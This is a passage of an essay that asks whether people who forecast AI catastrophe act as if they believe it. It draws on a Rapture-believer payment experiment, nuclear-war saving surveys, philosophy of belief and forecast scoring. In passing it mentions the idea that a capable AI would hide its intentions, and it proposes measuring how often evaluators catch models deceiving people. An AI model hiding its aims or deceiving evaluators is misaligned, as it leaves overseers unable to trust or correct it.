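The smallest later payment a person circled in place of $5 now shows how likely they thought they were to have any use for the money. A perfectly patient person who gave the Rapture a 50% chance of happening first would want at least $10, and one who gave it an 80% chance would want at least $25.

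Most people also want something extra just for waiting. To find out how much, the researchers made the same offer outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists have similar beliefs about Judgement Day and think it is near, but they hold that nobody can know the date.

The 29 Adventists behaved much like participants in ordinary studies of patience. Half would wait for $7 or less, and the average amount they required was about $20. Of the 23 Family Radio followers, 22 would not wait for anything under $500, and the other wanted $200.

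If $7 is the normal price of waiting, someone who gives the Rapture a probability *q* should ask for

7 / (1 − q)

dollars. Holding out for $500 therefore implies a belief of at least 98.6%, and even the follower who wanted $200 comes out at 96.5%. These figures fit what the followers said about themselves, since the vast majority told the researchers that they were certain.

The followers chose in private, so they were not showing off their faith to one another. Distrust of the researchers is a poor explanation too. A follower who turned down $500 for $5 out of distrust would have to think the cheque was almost certainly worthless, even though the researchers were paying everyone who took part $5 in cash. The sample was tiny, and about half of those who read the consent form declined. But some refused because the task looked like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, and they were probably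 stricter believers than the people who stayed.

A more serious weakness is that doubters could afford to act like believers. The choice had a 50% chance of counting for some participants and a 6% chance for others. Someone willing to wait for as little as $5 could expect about $79 if the choice counted, so refusing to wait cost about $37 on average in the 50% group and under $5 in the 6% group. The followers' choices did not differ noticeably between the groups, but a person with some private doubts might well give up $37 to stay loyal to God. Augenblick and colleagues wondered whether anyone would have turned down $5,000 or $5 million, but research ethics rules kept them from offering sums large enough to seem coercive. The best evidence that belief survived higher stakes is that several participants said they were making decisions outside the experiment such as spending their savings or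 winding down a business.

Marginal Revolution's *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016) concluded that such groups "really mean it, at least in the experimental context". That seems right. The inconsistency critique would not have applied to Camping's followers on 20 May, because they were acting on their belief, but their prediction still failed the next day.

Some believers took a while to accept that the Rapture had not come. On an online forum for believers, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay two hours after it was due, arguing that Camping had misread the time and that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, somebody pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The revisions went on until 23 May, when Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place.

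### What the Adventists believed

The Adventist comparison group resembles most people who worry about AI more than Camping's followers do. On average, the Adventists gave a 40% chance that Judgement Day would come within their lifetimes. Spread over 40 years, that is a chance of about 1.3% a year, which lies between the annual rates implied by Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years and a forecast of 20% over 15 years.

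Over the four weeks of the experiment, a risk of that size comes to 0.1%, which should have added less than one cent to the $7 price of waiting. The Adventists' choices looked entirely normal, as they should have given what the Adventists believed. A critic who took those choices as proof that they did not expect Judgement Day would have overlooked how small an effect the belief should have had over four weeks.

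### Saving and the fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe than the Rapture is, because it had no predicted date and most people thought it might never happen. In Gallup polls at the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 the share had dropped to 29%.

The economist Joel Slemrod expected such fears to affect saving, for the reason given by the saving rule. *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod 1986) added measures of how threatening nuclear war seemed to a standard equation for explaining how much Americans save. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. The test is weak because the clock's hands had moved only about a dozen times by then, and they reflect the views of the magazine's experts,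 who may have been more or less frightened than the public. Taxes, inflation and pensions also changed a lot over the same decades, and any of these could have affected saving.

Asking individuals avoids some of these problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were more likely than others to be running down their savings instead of adding to them. Their saving had also changed for the worse, and they planned to save less in future relative to their current saving. The link remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences between respondents.

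They found that the link was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. A significant link can still be small, and there are theoretical reasons to expect a small one here. Someone in 1983 who saw a 50% chance of world war within ten years, and a one in three chance of dying if it came, would have put their risk of dying in it at about 17%. Under the saving rule, that risk would lead the 35-year-old in the earlier example to cut their saving from 27% of income to 21%. A change of that size is big enough to show up in a survey of many people, but nobody could spot it from one person's bank account.

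The survey also doesn't prove that fear caused the low saving. An anxious or fatalistic person might both expect war and neglect their finances, and a questionnaire can only partly correct for temperament. By October 1990 Iraq had invaded Kuwait, oil prices had jumped and the American economy was in recession, so people who feared war may have had other worries about money. Americans also saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983, even though far fewer of them expected a war. Fear of war may still have lowered saving, but something else evidently had a larger effect.

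Many people who expected a nuclear war did very little about it. The psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies for *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986). She wrote that people's beliefs, feelings and actions were fairly consistent on most subjects, but that ordinary people's beliefs about nuclear war were badly out of line with their feelings and actions. Those actions included political activity as well as preparations for survival, so the mismatch isn't explained by people campaigning instead of digging shelters.

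Critics of AI forecasters could argue that if half the country gave even odds of a world war and hardly anyone acted, perhaps the people answering Gallup did not mean it. Some of them probably didn't, since people often tell pollsters "50%" when they have no idea. But people can believe in a danger and still do little about it when they have few good options, as ordinary citizens did then. Leaving for New Zealand would have meant giving up their job and friends, and one more letter to Congress was unlikely to prevent a war. Most people who worry about AI without working on it are in a similar position.

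### The RAND pension story

In one story about the Cold War, nuclear experts behaved as critics think AI forecasters should. Mowshowitz writes that employees of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military on nuclear strategy, "famously" paid nothing into their pensions because they expected to die before they could draw them. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster.

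He cites no source for the story. A first-hand recollection would help, for instance from Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, but it could establish only what he and a few friends did. A claim about RAND's employees in general would need payroll records and a comparison group, like the Adventists in San Francisco. Plenty of people in their twenties put off paying into a pension for reasons unrelated to nuclear war, so the story would be evidence of fear only if RAND's employees contributed less than, for example, engineers of the same age at an aircraft company.

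If it is true, it implies a very high forecast. Under the saving rule, a 35-year-old facing a constant yearly risk of nuclear death should stop saving altogether only when that risk reaches about 3.3%, which amounts to a 63% chance of dying in a nuclear war before retiring at 65. An analyst who thought the risk was 2% a year should still have saved 11% of his income.

So the RAND story should carry very little weight in arguments about AI, because it is an anecdote that may describe a handful of young men. Critics of people like Hubinger could use it to say that real experts on catastrophe gave up their pensions while AI researchers keep theirs, and defenders of Soares could cite it as a precedent, but the evidence is too weak for either use.

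### *When Prophecy Fails*

Published accounts of believers can also be unreliable, even when they look careful. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with paid observers, all posing as believers. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that when no flood came, the group kept its beliefs and began eagerly seeking converts, which it had previously avoided. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which describes how people deal with beliefs that conflict with each other or with the evidence.

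Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly opened archives to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been seeking converts well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, had sent press releases and had lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the flood failed to arrive, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The observers also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the events at the climax of the book.

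Kelly also says that the psychologists knew their central claims were false. That is harder to prove than that the claims were false, but the book is unreliable evidence either way. Several later studies of failed prophecies, including two on Jehovah's Witnesses, also found that failure made groups recruit less. Kelly thinks scholars overestimated how often such groups survive because the survivors are easier to find and study. The online forum after Camping's prophecy could mislead in the same way, since a follower who stopped believing on 21 May had little reason to keep posting.

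Riecken's role is the most useful part of this history for judging AI forecasters. People who tell a reporter or a sceptical friend what they are doing about the end of the world are performing for an audience, and that audience can influence their behaviour. The Rapture experiment is more trustworthy because participants chose alone and the researchers recorded their choices directly.

### The same test with AI forecasts

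Camping's followers were ideal subjects because they were almost certain and had a date less than two weeks away. Few AI forecasters have either. In this they resemble the many people after the First World War who thought that modern weapons would destroy civilisation, usually without saying which weapon or when. As Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* recounts, those people put their hopes in disarmament, the League of Nations and a treaty to limit warships. Their belief showed in politics, and a study of their savings might have missed it completely. (The war they feared did come, though civilisation survived it.)

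Suppose someone nevertheless offered AI forecasters a choice between $1,000 now and a larger sum later. The table shows how big the later sum would have to be to make up for the risk of extinction alone, leaving out ordinary impatience.

| Forecast of extinction | In four weeks | In one year | In five years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over 10 years (Hubinger's minimum) | $1,001 | $1,011 | $1,054 | $1,111 |
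| 20% over 15 years | $1,001 | $1,015 | $1,077 | $1,160 |
| 50% over 10 years (Soares's minimum) | $1,005 | $1,072 | $1,414 | $2,000 |
| 99% over 10 years (Bloom's professor) | $1,036 | $1,585 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The test that clearly identified Camping's followers would not detect Bloom's professor. Offered $5 now or more in four weeks, he should ask for about $7.25 to wait, while a typical Adventist asked for $7. With a ten-year delay the test would easily identify him, but people with the forecasts of 10% and 20% should still ask for only slightly more than an ordinary person would.

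A similar test of people who predict AI catastrophe would need larger sums as well as later payment dates. An Adventist who wanted $7 in four weeks instead of $5 now was asking for 40% more. Compounded over a year, that rate would turn $5 into almost $400, which is far too high to reflect how people plan their lives. When only a few dollars are at stake, the nuisance of holding on to a cheque affects the choice more than beliefs about humanity's future do, but it would matter much less with $1,000.

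A workable study could recruit people who expect AI catastrophe and a comparison group of similar age, income and occupation who don't. Each participant would choose privately between $1,000 now and various sums in one, five and ten years. A trustee would hold the money in government bonds so that participants could trust it to arrive. The researchers would ask for detailed forecasts only after these choices, as Augenblick and colleagues did with their more pointed questions, because people who have just announced a 50% p(doom) may feel obliged to choose accordingly.

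The number of participants needed depends on the forecast. Suppose people's normal rates of impatience have a standard deviation of ten percentage points a year, which is probably optimistic. The study would then need about 35 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a 50% forecast over ten years, and about 700 in each for the forecast of 20% over 15 years. If the researchers paid out to only one participant in 20, the larger version would require around $100,000 in prizes, which an interested foundation could afford.

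Forecasters who name a period of special danger would be easier to test. Suppose someone sees little risk before 2030 but a 30% chance of extinction during 2030 and 2031, and normally wants a 5% return each year. Ignoring AI, they should accept $1,103 at the end of 2031 in place of $1,000 at the end of 2029. Taking their forecast into account, they should require $1,575. Their choices between other pairs of years should look normal. Ordinary impatience doesn't jump in 2030, so a jump at the forecaster's own dates would be strong evidence that they believed their forecast.

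The researchers would also have to ask what participants expect money to be worth. Expecting abundance or extinction favours taking the $1,000 now, while expecting unemployment favours waiting. A forecaster who fears both extinction and unemployment might show no unusual impatience, and it would be wrong to conclude that they believed in neither. People who would give the money to AI safety work might also take it now, because they may think a donation does far more good today than in five years.

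The up-front bets that Yudkowsky and Colbourn accepted are informal versions of this experiment. Each had one participant, a volunteer who chose in public, and nobody offered the same terms to a comparison group.

Forecasts about jobs are much easier to test because everyone can be paid on the same day, so impatience doesn't affect their choices. A researcher could offer people at AI companies either a guaranteed $100 in June 2030 or a larger sum on that date, paid only if American unemployment has reached 10% by then, as Amodei said it might. Someone who thinks this has an even chance of happening should choose the larger sum once it passes $200, or a little sooner if they would need the money more in a slump. An employee who calls mass unemployment almost inevitable but won't choose the larger sum until it reaches $1,000 is acting as if the chance were about 10%.

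## What behaviour shows about sincerity, and what sincerity shows about truth

Until somebody runs such an experiment on people who predict AI catastrophe, critics have to judge them by their everyday behaviour. How much that behaviour reveals about their sincerity depends on how clearly their forecast implies that they should act differently. Camping's prediction clearly implied what his followers should do with their money, but few AI forecasts have such clear financial implications.

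| Forecast | Conduct that critics find missing | How clearly the forecast calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% chance of extinction within ten years | Spending retirement savings | Clearly |
| 90% chance of mass unemployment by a set date | Accepting an even-money bet on it | Clearly, for someone who often bets and accepts the terms |
| Near-certain end of most paid work | Dropping warnings about a lasting shortage of workers | Clearly |
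| 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Stopping retirement saving | Depends on caution and on what survivors would live on |
| 10–20% chance of extinction | Quitting a job at an AI company | Depends on whether a careful company lowers the risk |
| 10–20% chance of extinction | Buying put options | Depends on their price and on how much warning there will be |
| 10–20% chance of extinction | Stopping retirement saving | Hardly at all, since a modest cut is enough |

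Hinton, Hubinger, Alexander and most other prominent people in this debate belong in the bottom rows, but critics tend to describe forecasters who belong in the top rows.

### How strong the evidence is

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Here, one hypothesis is that a forecaster believes the stated forecast, and the other is that the forecaster only claims to. To update on the evidence, a critic multiplies:

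odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone says there is a 20% risk of catastrophe and owns no put options. If 95% of people who sincerely hold this forecast own none, and 99% of people who only claim to hold it own none, then owning none is 1.04 times as likely (99/95) for an insincere forecaster as for a sincere one. A critic who began with even odds on the forecaster's sincerity should lower that probability only from 50% to 49%, so the critic learns almost nothing by asking about put options.

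The case is different for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and saves normally. If 30% of sincere believers and 95% of the others would save normally, the others are about 3.2 times as likely to do so, and the chance that this person is sincere falls from 50% to 24%. This is moderate evidence of disbelief, and it would justify Bloom's bet on the professor if Bloom knew that the professor was saving.

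Nobody has measured these percentages, and the ones in the table are only illustrations.

| What the forecaster says and does | Sincere believers who do this | Others who do this | Likelihood ratio | Chance of sincerity, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 20%, owns no puts | 95% | 99% | 1.04 against | 49% |
| Says 20%, owns puts | 5% | 1% | 5 in favour | 83% |
| Says 99%, saves normally | 30% | 95% | 3.2 against | 24% |
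| Says 99%, has stopped saving | 70% | 5% | 14 in favour | 93% |
| Says 90% on mass unemployment, bets often, refuses a clear even-money bet | 15% | 90% | 6 against | 14% |
| Says 50%, gives a third of income to prevention | 4% | 0.2% | 20 in favour | 95% |

Owning puts is much better evidence of sincerity than not owning them is of insincerity. The same is true of giving away a third of one's income, as Henry does. Economists call such an action a costly signal, because it would be expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. Most sincere people never send one, so its absence is weak evidence of insincerity.

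The most doubtful number in the table is the 30% of sincere believers who would go on saving as usual. Many people who expected a nuclear war did very little about it, and people with fatal illnesses change their finances less than one might expect. If 70% of sincere believers would keep saving out of habit, the ratio drops from 3.2 to 1.4, and the chance of sincerity falls only to 42%.

Further examples of inconsistency may also add little to the critics' case, because they may share a cause. Suppose a forecaster pays into a pension, has a mortgage and owns life insurance. If each had a likelihood ratio of 3.2 and they were independent, the combined ratio would be about 32. But if one habit of living conventionally explains all three, the mortgage and the insurance add almost nothing to what the critic learned from the pension.

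### Between belief and pretence

The calculation divides forecasters into people who believe what they say and people who don't, but Bloom's professor may be somewhere in between. Philosophers and psychologists have described several such states, and each would lead him to behave differently.

In 2007 visitors began walking out on a glass platform 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. They believed it would hold, or they would have stayed off it, but one woman clung to the side and didn't dare move to the middle. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) attributes this to what she calls an alief, an automatic bundle of impressions, feelings and impulses that can conflict with a belief. Gendler herself once left her wallet at home, borrowed cash from a friend, and then rooted through her bag for the wallet to put the cash in.

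A forecaster might similarly believe that AI will kill everyone while everyday sights and routines make them feel that life will go on. This could explain how the professor was funny about a lethal virus, but it is a poor explanation for paying into a pension. Gendler points out that people in her examples would still bet in line with their beliefs if asked. So a forecaster might let monthly pension payments run for years without thinking about them, but should want to cancel them once someone raises the subject, as Bloom did. Not everyone accepts that aliefs exist. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases.

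The philosopher Daniel Dennett described another state, "belief in belief", in which someone thinks they ought to believe something. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Belief*, on the website Read the Sequences, illustrates it with Carl Sagan's story of a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see the dragon, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it is inaudible, and when they offer to throw flour in the air to reveal its outline, he says flour passes through it. Yudkowsky argues that the man must have an accurate picture of an empty garage somewhere in his mind, because he knows in advance which results he will have to explain away.

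Critics could turn this story against people who share Yudkowsky's fears. When Cowen proposes a test using share prices, they reply that the end will come too suddenly for prices to move. The comparison would be fair if they had invented this reply to escape the test, but the idea that a capable AI would hide its intentions was part of the case for worrying long before Cowen proposed his trade. Yudkowsky also suggests that people who really believe something will risk predictions that could fail, so critics should ask whether a forecaster who rejects Cowen's test has offered any other test.

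Robin Hanson, another economist at George Mason University, thinks people reason abstractly about things far away in time or space and concretely about things nearby. In *Far is Hypocritical*, he quotes research suggesting that people's cherished values guide their judgements about distant situations, but that they may not act on those values when the time comes. *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs* gives a possible reason. People's thoughts have to produce good decisions and also make a good impression on others, and Hanson suspects that thinking about distant things mostly serves to make a good impression.

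On this account, the professor could sincerely tell an audience that humanity will be gone in ten years and fill in a pension form the next morning, because extinction is a far subject and the form is a near one. His conduct should change as the date approaches. The account also gives a reason to doubt his ten-year forecast. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records Hanson's view that people are overconfident about distant, abstract things. He adds that people give different dates when the question about AI is framed differently, for instance as when most people will lose their jobs.

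Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, argues that people use the word "belief" for two different attitudes. A factual belief, such as that dogs have noses, guides what someone does in every setting and changes in response to contrary evidence whether they like it or not. A religious credence is part of someone's identity and affects their behaviour mainly in certain settings. For instance, Vezo people in Madagascar were more likely to say that the dead could think if they had heard about a dead person in a story about ritual than if they had heard a plain description of a corpse. The Itza' Maya say that some humans turn into animals, but they don't worry that the pork they eat might be a person.

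Van Leeuwen (2026), in *The wide angle*, says that views on climate change can become badges of identity in the same way as religious attitudes, because "anything can be sacralized". If some people hold AI forecasts like this, they will talk about doom at conferences and on forums but ignore it when managing their money.

They will also keep believing the forecast when the evidence goes against it. Van Leeuwen contrasts the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, which vanished when little happened, with doomsday cults that carry on after the predicted date has passed. His point about cults is weaker now that Kelly has undermined the most famous case, described in *When Prophecy Fails*.

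A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that much of the conduct he describes fits an ordinary belief held with less than full confidence. Someone who prays for a sick relative and also calls a doctor can't be certain that prayer works, but might well be 75% sure. The objection is even stronger for most AI forecasts, because someone with a p(doom) of only 20% can quite consistently save for a pension.

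The review also points out that people feel no need to reconcile what they imagine with what they believe, so if credence is like imagining, conflicts between credence and fact shouldn't bother them either. But some AI forecasters are bothered, which is a sign of ordinary belief. Mounk admitted that he finds it hard to act on what he thinks he knows, and a member of the Effective Altruism Forum regretted every pension payment.

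| State of mind | Where the forecast should affect conduct | Where it should not | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary belief | Wherever it matters, in proportion to the stated probability | Where the forecast makes no difference | Offer a private choice with real money |
| Belief with a contrary alief | Deliberate choices, including bets | Moods, reflexes and habits | Ask the person to reconsider a habit |
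| Belief in belief | Stating and defending the forecast | Anything that depends on what will really happen | See whether excuses come before the test |
| Far thinking | Talk about distant times and other people | This year's plans | Check again when the date is close |
| Religious credence | Settings where the group meets | Home, work and the bank | See whether contrary evidence changes the forecast |
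| Pretence | Public statements | Private talk and private choices | Compare public statements with private messages |

Philosophers disagree about which of these people believe the forecast. In *Alief or belief?*, Albahari (2013) describes a dispute over whether to identify beliefs by what people sincerely endorse or by what they do and feel. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* that we should care most about people's overall ways of acting and reacting. By that standard, a professor who honestly puts the risk at 99% but plans for old age doesn't believe his own figure. But only the last row of the table describes a liar, so showing that someone's conduct doesn't match their forecast usually doesn't show that they are dishonest.

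### From sincerity to truth

Even proof that the professor was lying would not settle whether AI will kill everyone. Rejecting a claim because the person making it doesn't live by it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". A doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer, because the doctor's habits don't change the evidence about what happens to smokers.

Shahzeen Attari, who studies how people think about energy use, faced this argument after giving a seminar, when an audience member asked why anyone should listen to her, since she had flown there. In *No One's Perfect*, published in Behavioral Scientist, she writes that she would take dieting advice from an overweight doctor if the doctor's argument held up, because she doesn't know what constraints led to the doctor's weight.

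Her condition that the argument holds up matters because people who can check the argument have little need to know whether the speaker is sincere. People who can't check it are relying on the speaker's word, so signs of insincerity are relevant to them. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, cite the philosopher Douglas Walton for the related point that personal attacks can sometimes help by drawing attention to an advocate's biases.

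Anyone can read the published arguments that advanced AI would be hard to control and look for weak steps. But when an employee says that an unreleased model has frightened the people who built it, outsiders can only decide how far to trust the employee.

An example shows how much an expert's sincerity can matter to a reader. Suppose a reader who can't judge the arguments puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, and an expert then warns that the danger is serious. The reader thinks a sincere expert would be three times as likely to give this warning if a catastrophe were coming as if one were not, so a sincere warning would raise the estimate to about 14%. An insincere warning would leave it at 5%. If the reader thinks the expert is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, the estimate becomes the average of the two, about 9.3%.

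If the reader then learns that an expert who says 99% saves normally, the chance that the expert is sincere drops to 24% and the reader's forecast drops to 7.1%. If the expert instead says 20% and owns no put options, the forecast drops to 9.2%. So the inconsistency critique lowers this reader's forecast by about two percentage points in its best case and by a tenth of a point in the common case. A reader who had already worked through the expert's evidence would have even less reason to change the forecast.

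### How audiences react to hypocrisy

Audiences care about hypocrisy much more than this, at least on climate change. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) reported on a survey of about 3,000 people by Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber, which found that Americans were more likely to follow advice on saving energy from scientists who used little energy themselves. For the 2019 paper, the three asked another 3,646 people whether a researcher's habits also affect support for public policies.

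Each participant read about a leading climate researcher who gives a talk, tells the audience to use less energy and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Someone then asks how much energy he uses at home. Each participant read one of two versions of what follows, assigned at random. In one, he has a modest house, a low energy bill, green electricity and efficient appliances. In the other, he has a large house and a high energy bill, and hasn't bothered with green electricity or efficient appliances.

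Attari and colleagues combined participants' ratings of the researcher on six statements into a credibility score from −1 to +1. He averaged +0.51 with the low bill and +0.07 with the high one. In the earlier research, the scores were +0.55 and 0.00. Support for five of the six policies was lower when the researcher had the high bill, mostly by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the difference was 0.07 points, which could easily be due to chance.

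The design exaggerates the loss of credibility. One of the six statements was that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with his advice, and anyone who read the story properly would agree with it in one version and disagree in the other. A three-point drop on that statement alone would account for more than half of the difference between +0.51 and +0.07.

The participants also seem to have judged the man and his policies largely separately. Giving him the high bill instead of the low one lowered his credibility by 22% of the full range of that scale, but lowered support for his policies by only about 5% of the range. Even that smaller drop is too large if they were judging the policies on their merits, because his own energy use has no bearing on whether a carbon tax works.

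According to the paper's statistical model, the share of people who intended to save energy at home ranged from 32% among those who gave the researcher the lowest possible credibility rating to 92% among those who gave him the highest. But people who already cared about climate change were more likely to trust him, so his energy bill can't explain the whole range. The study also measured only stated intentions, in an online group that was more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole.

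In a separate survey, 1,772 people assessed a version of the researcher who had once flown often or used a lot of energy but had since cut back. His credibility recovered almost completely, even when he still took two flights a year. People judged him on his current behaviour. If audiences treat AI researchers the same way, someone who leaves an AI company should be more persuasive than someone who stays and gives the same warnings, and having worked there shouldn't count much against the person who left.

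The comparison between climate and AI researchers works only for some kinds of conduct. A climate researcher who heats a large house adds to the problem, but an AI researcher who fears extinction doesn't make it more likely by saving for a pension. Working at a company that builds powerful AI is a closer parallel. Audiences in Attari's research were more forgiving of flights than of high energy use at home, even though flying accounts for more of a typical climate researcher's emissions. The paper suggests that people may excuse flying because the job requires it. AI researchers could reasonably ask for similar allowances for what their own jobs require.

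Attari's life shows how hard it would be to satisfy every critic. She is a vegetarian without children, lives close to her work and has turned down some trips, but she still flies to see family and friends, and she says there is always more that a person could do. The same is true of preparing for an AI catastrophe. If a sincere forecaster had a 70% chance of doing each of ten things expected of them, there would be a 97% chance that they had left at least one undone. A critic who looks through someone's whole life for an inconsistency will almost always find one, so finding one is weak evidence of insincerity.

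### Testing sceptics and optimists

Critics seldom apply the same test to people who doubt that AI will change much. Someone who calls AI a bubble could short the shares of AI companies, or at least stop holding them. There don't seem to be figures on how many sceptics do either. Many people who worry about AI have a pension, and a sceptic with an ordinary American index fund similarly has a good deal of money in companies that depend on AI.

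Sceptics can give the same excuses, and some of them are good. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that AI shares will halve over the next three years and a 40% chance that they will double. Shorting $100 of them has an expected result of

0.6 × $50 − 0.4 × $100 = −$10

This person thinks a crash is the most likely outcome but would still lose money on average by betting on it. On these numbers, shorting makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of a crash is above two-thirds. A writer who says that AI is obviously about to collapse doesn't have this excuse for not shorting, and critics could ask how that writer's retirement savings are invested.

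Some sceptics have shown their sincerity by betting on their views. Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against explosive growth. In 2016 the economist Rob Seamans bet Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that robots would not take half of all warehouse jobs within ten years. Mollick expected employment in the industry to fall to 450,000, but it has risen to about 1.8 million, four times his forecast, according to an article from the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of technology. Mollick was wrong even though he had put his reputation behind his forecast, which is more than most forecasters do.

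Owning a bunker does not prove that an AI optimist secretly expects disaster, just as not owning put options does not prove that someone is complacent. An executive who promises abundance can be 98% sure that everything will be fine and still want a shelter stocked with food. Henry's design costs less than $10,000. If there is a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic, and the shelter would raise the owner's chance of surviving it by ten percentage points, it lowers their overall risk of death by 0.2 points. Paying $10,000 for that reduction is like valuing one's life at $5 million, well below the figure that American regulators use.

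Saving is a better test for optimists. Anyone who is sure that AI will soon make everybody rich has as little reason to save as Bloom's professor, so Bloom's question applies equally to an optimist who pays the maximum into a pension.

### Better grounds for weighing a forecast

Conduct is a poor guide to who is right. A forecaster's record on questions that have already been answered is a better one, and the most direct. A common measure of that record is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.81 and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36, so the Brier score penalizes confident errors more heavily.

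In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores on the question were 0.95 and 0.84, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Across this question and three others on AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. Across all the tournament's questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

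These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI will improve slowly. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone can correctly predict that AI will excel at mathematics and still be wrong about whether it will be dangerous.

Forecasts have often overestimated how many jobs automation would eliminate. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would take over the field within five years. The R Street Institute notes that radiologists are still in great demand and earn over $500,000 a year on average in the United States. It also cites a 2015 prediction by the research firm Gartner that automation would eliminate a third of all jobs within a decade. A list of failures can't show how often these forecasters are right, but Hinton's mistake should make people cautious about his views on employment. He was right that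 AI would get good at reading scans but wrong about what hospitals would do with it. His fear that AI will escape human control depends much less on how employers behave.

A forecaster's short-term predictions are most useful for judging their long-term prediction when both follow from the same view of the world. Someone who thinks that AI will kill everyone because it will learn to deceive its developers should be able to predict how often evaluators will catch models deceiving people next year, and whether more capable models will do it more often. Someone who thinks this fear is a fantasy should be willing to give a lower number. Whoever predicts better over several years deserves some trust on the larger question. A prediction that next year's models will be better at programming doesn't help distinguish the two views, since both forecasters would make it.

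The passage of time will also test the most extreme forecasts, but ten years without catastrophe would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's. The professor's forecast gives humanity only a 10% chance of surviving the first five years. If humanity does survive them, the odds in favour of his forecast, compared with one of no danger, should fall by a factor of ten. After ten years, the corresponding odds should halve for a forecast of 50% over the decade and fall by only a tenth for Hubinger's minimum of 10%.

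None of this is possible unless forecasters give probabilities and dates, and say what would count as being right. Early in 2026, Elon Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year. The year is almost over, but people can still argue about whether he was right, because he said "might" and never explained how to measure smartness. Probabilities also let critics look for contradictions without asking whether forecasters save for retirement. If someone gives a 30% chance that superhuman AI will exist by 2036 and a 40% chance that superhuman AI will have killed everyone by then, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

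Incentives are a good reason to discount a forecast even when the forecaster is sincere. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of philosophers and students at Boston University, suspect that the heads of AI companies have come to believe their own hype about AI's prospects and aren't lying. In that case, tests of sincerity would not detect the problem, because a chief executive who has talked himself into a forecast will be willing to bet on it.

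The same essay finds a similar bias among AI's critics. AI threatens the income and status of writers, artists and academics, who therefore have a motive to accept weak arguments against it. The essay quotes Bloom himself, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber. Kumar and colleagues add that motives don't refute either side's arguments, which have to be answered directly.

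How much to discount a forecast depends on how likely the forecaster would be to make it if it were false. Suppose an independent economist would warn of mass job loss with 60% probability if it were coming and 20% if it weren't. The warning is then three times as likely if the forecast is true, and it should raise a listener's estimate of the chance of mass job loss from 20% to 43%. The head of an AI company, whose investors like to hear that the product can replace workers, might give the same warning with 80% probability if it were true and 60% if it were false. That ratio is only about 1.3, so the listener's estimate should rise from 20% to 25%. The executive's warning is still weak evidence that job loss is coming, and a listener would be wrong to treat it as evidence of the opposite.

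By the same reasoning, claims deserve extra weight when they go against the speaker's interests. Anthropic's Peter McCrory, for instance, undercut his chief executive's best-known forecast when he played down AI's effect on the labour market. The R Street Institute says much the same about jobs, but it campaigns against restrictions on technology and would probably have said so anyway.
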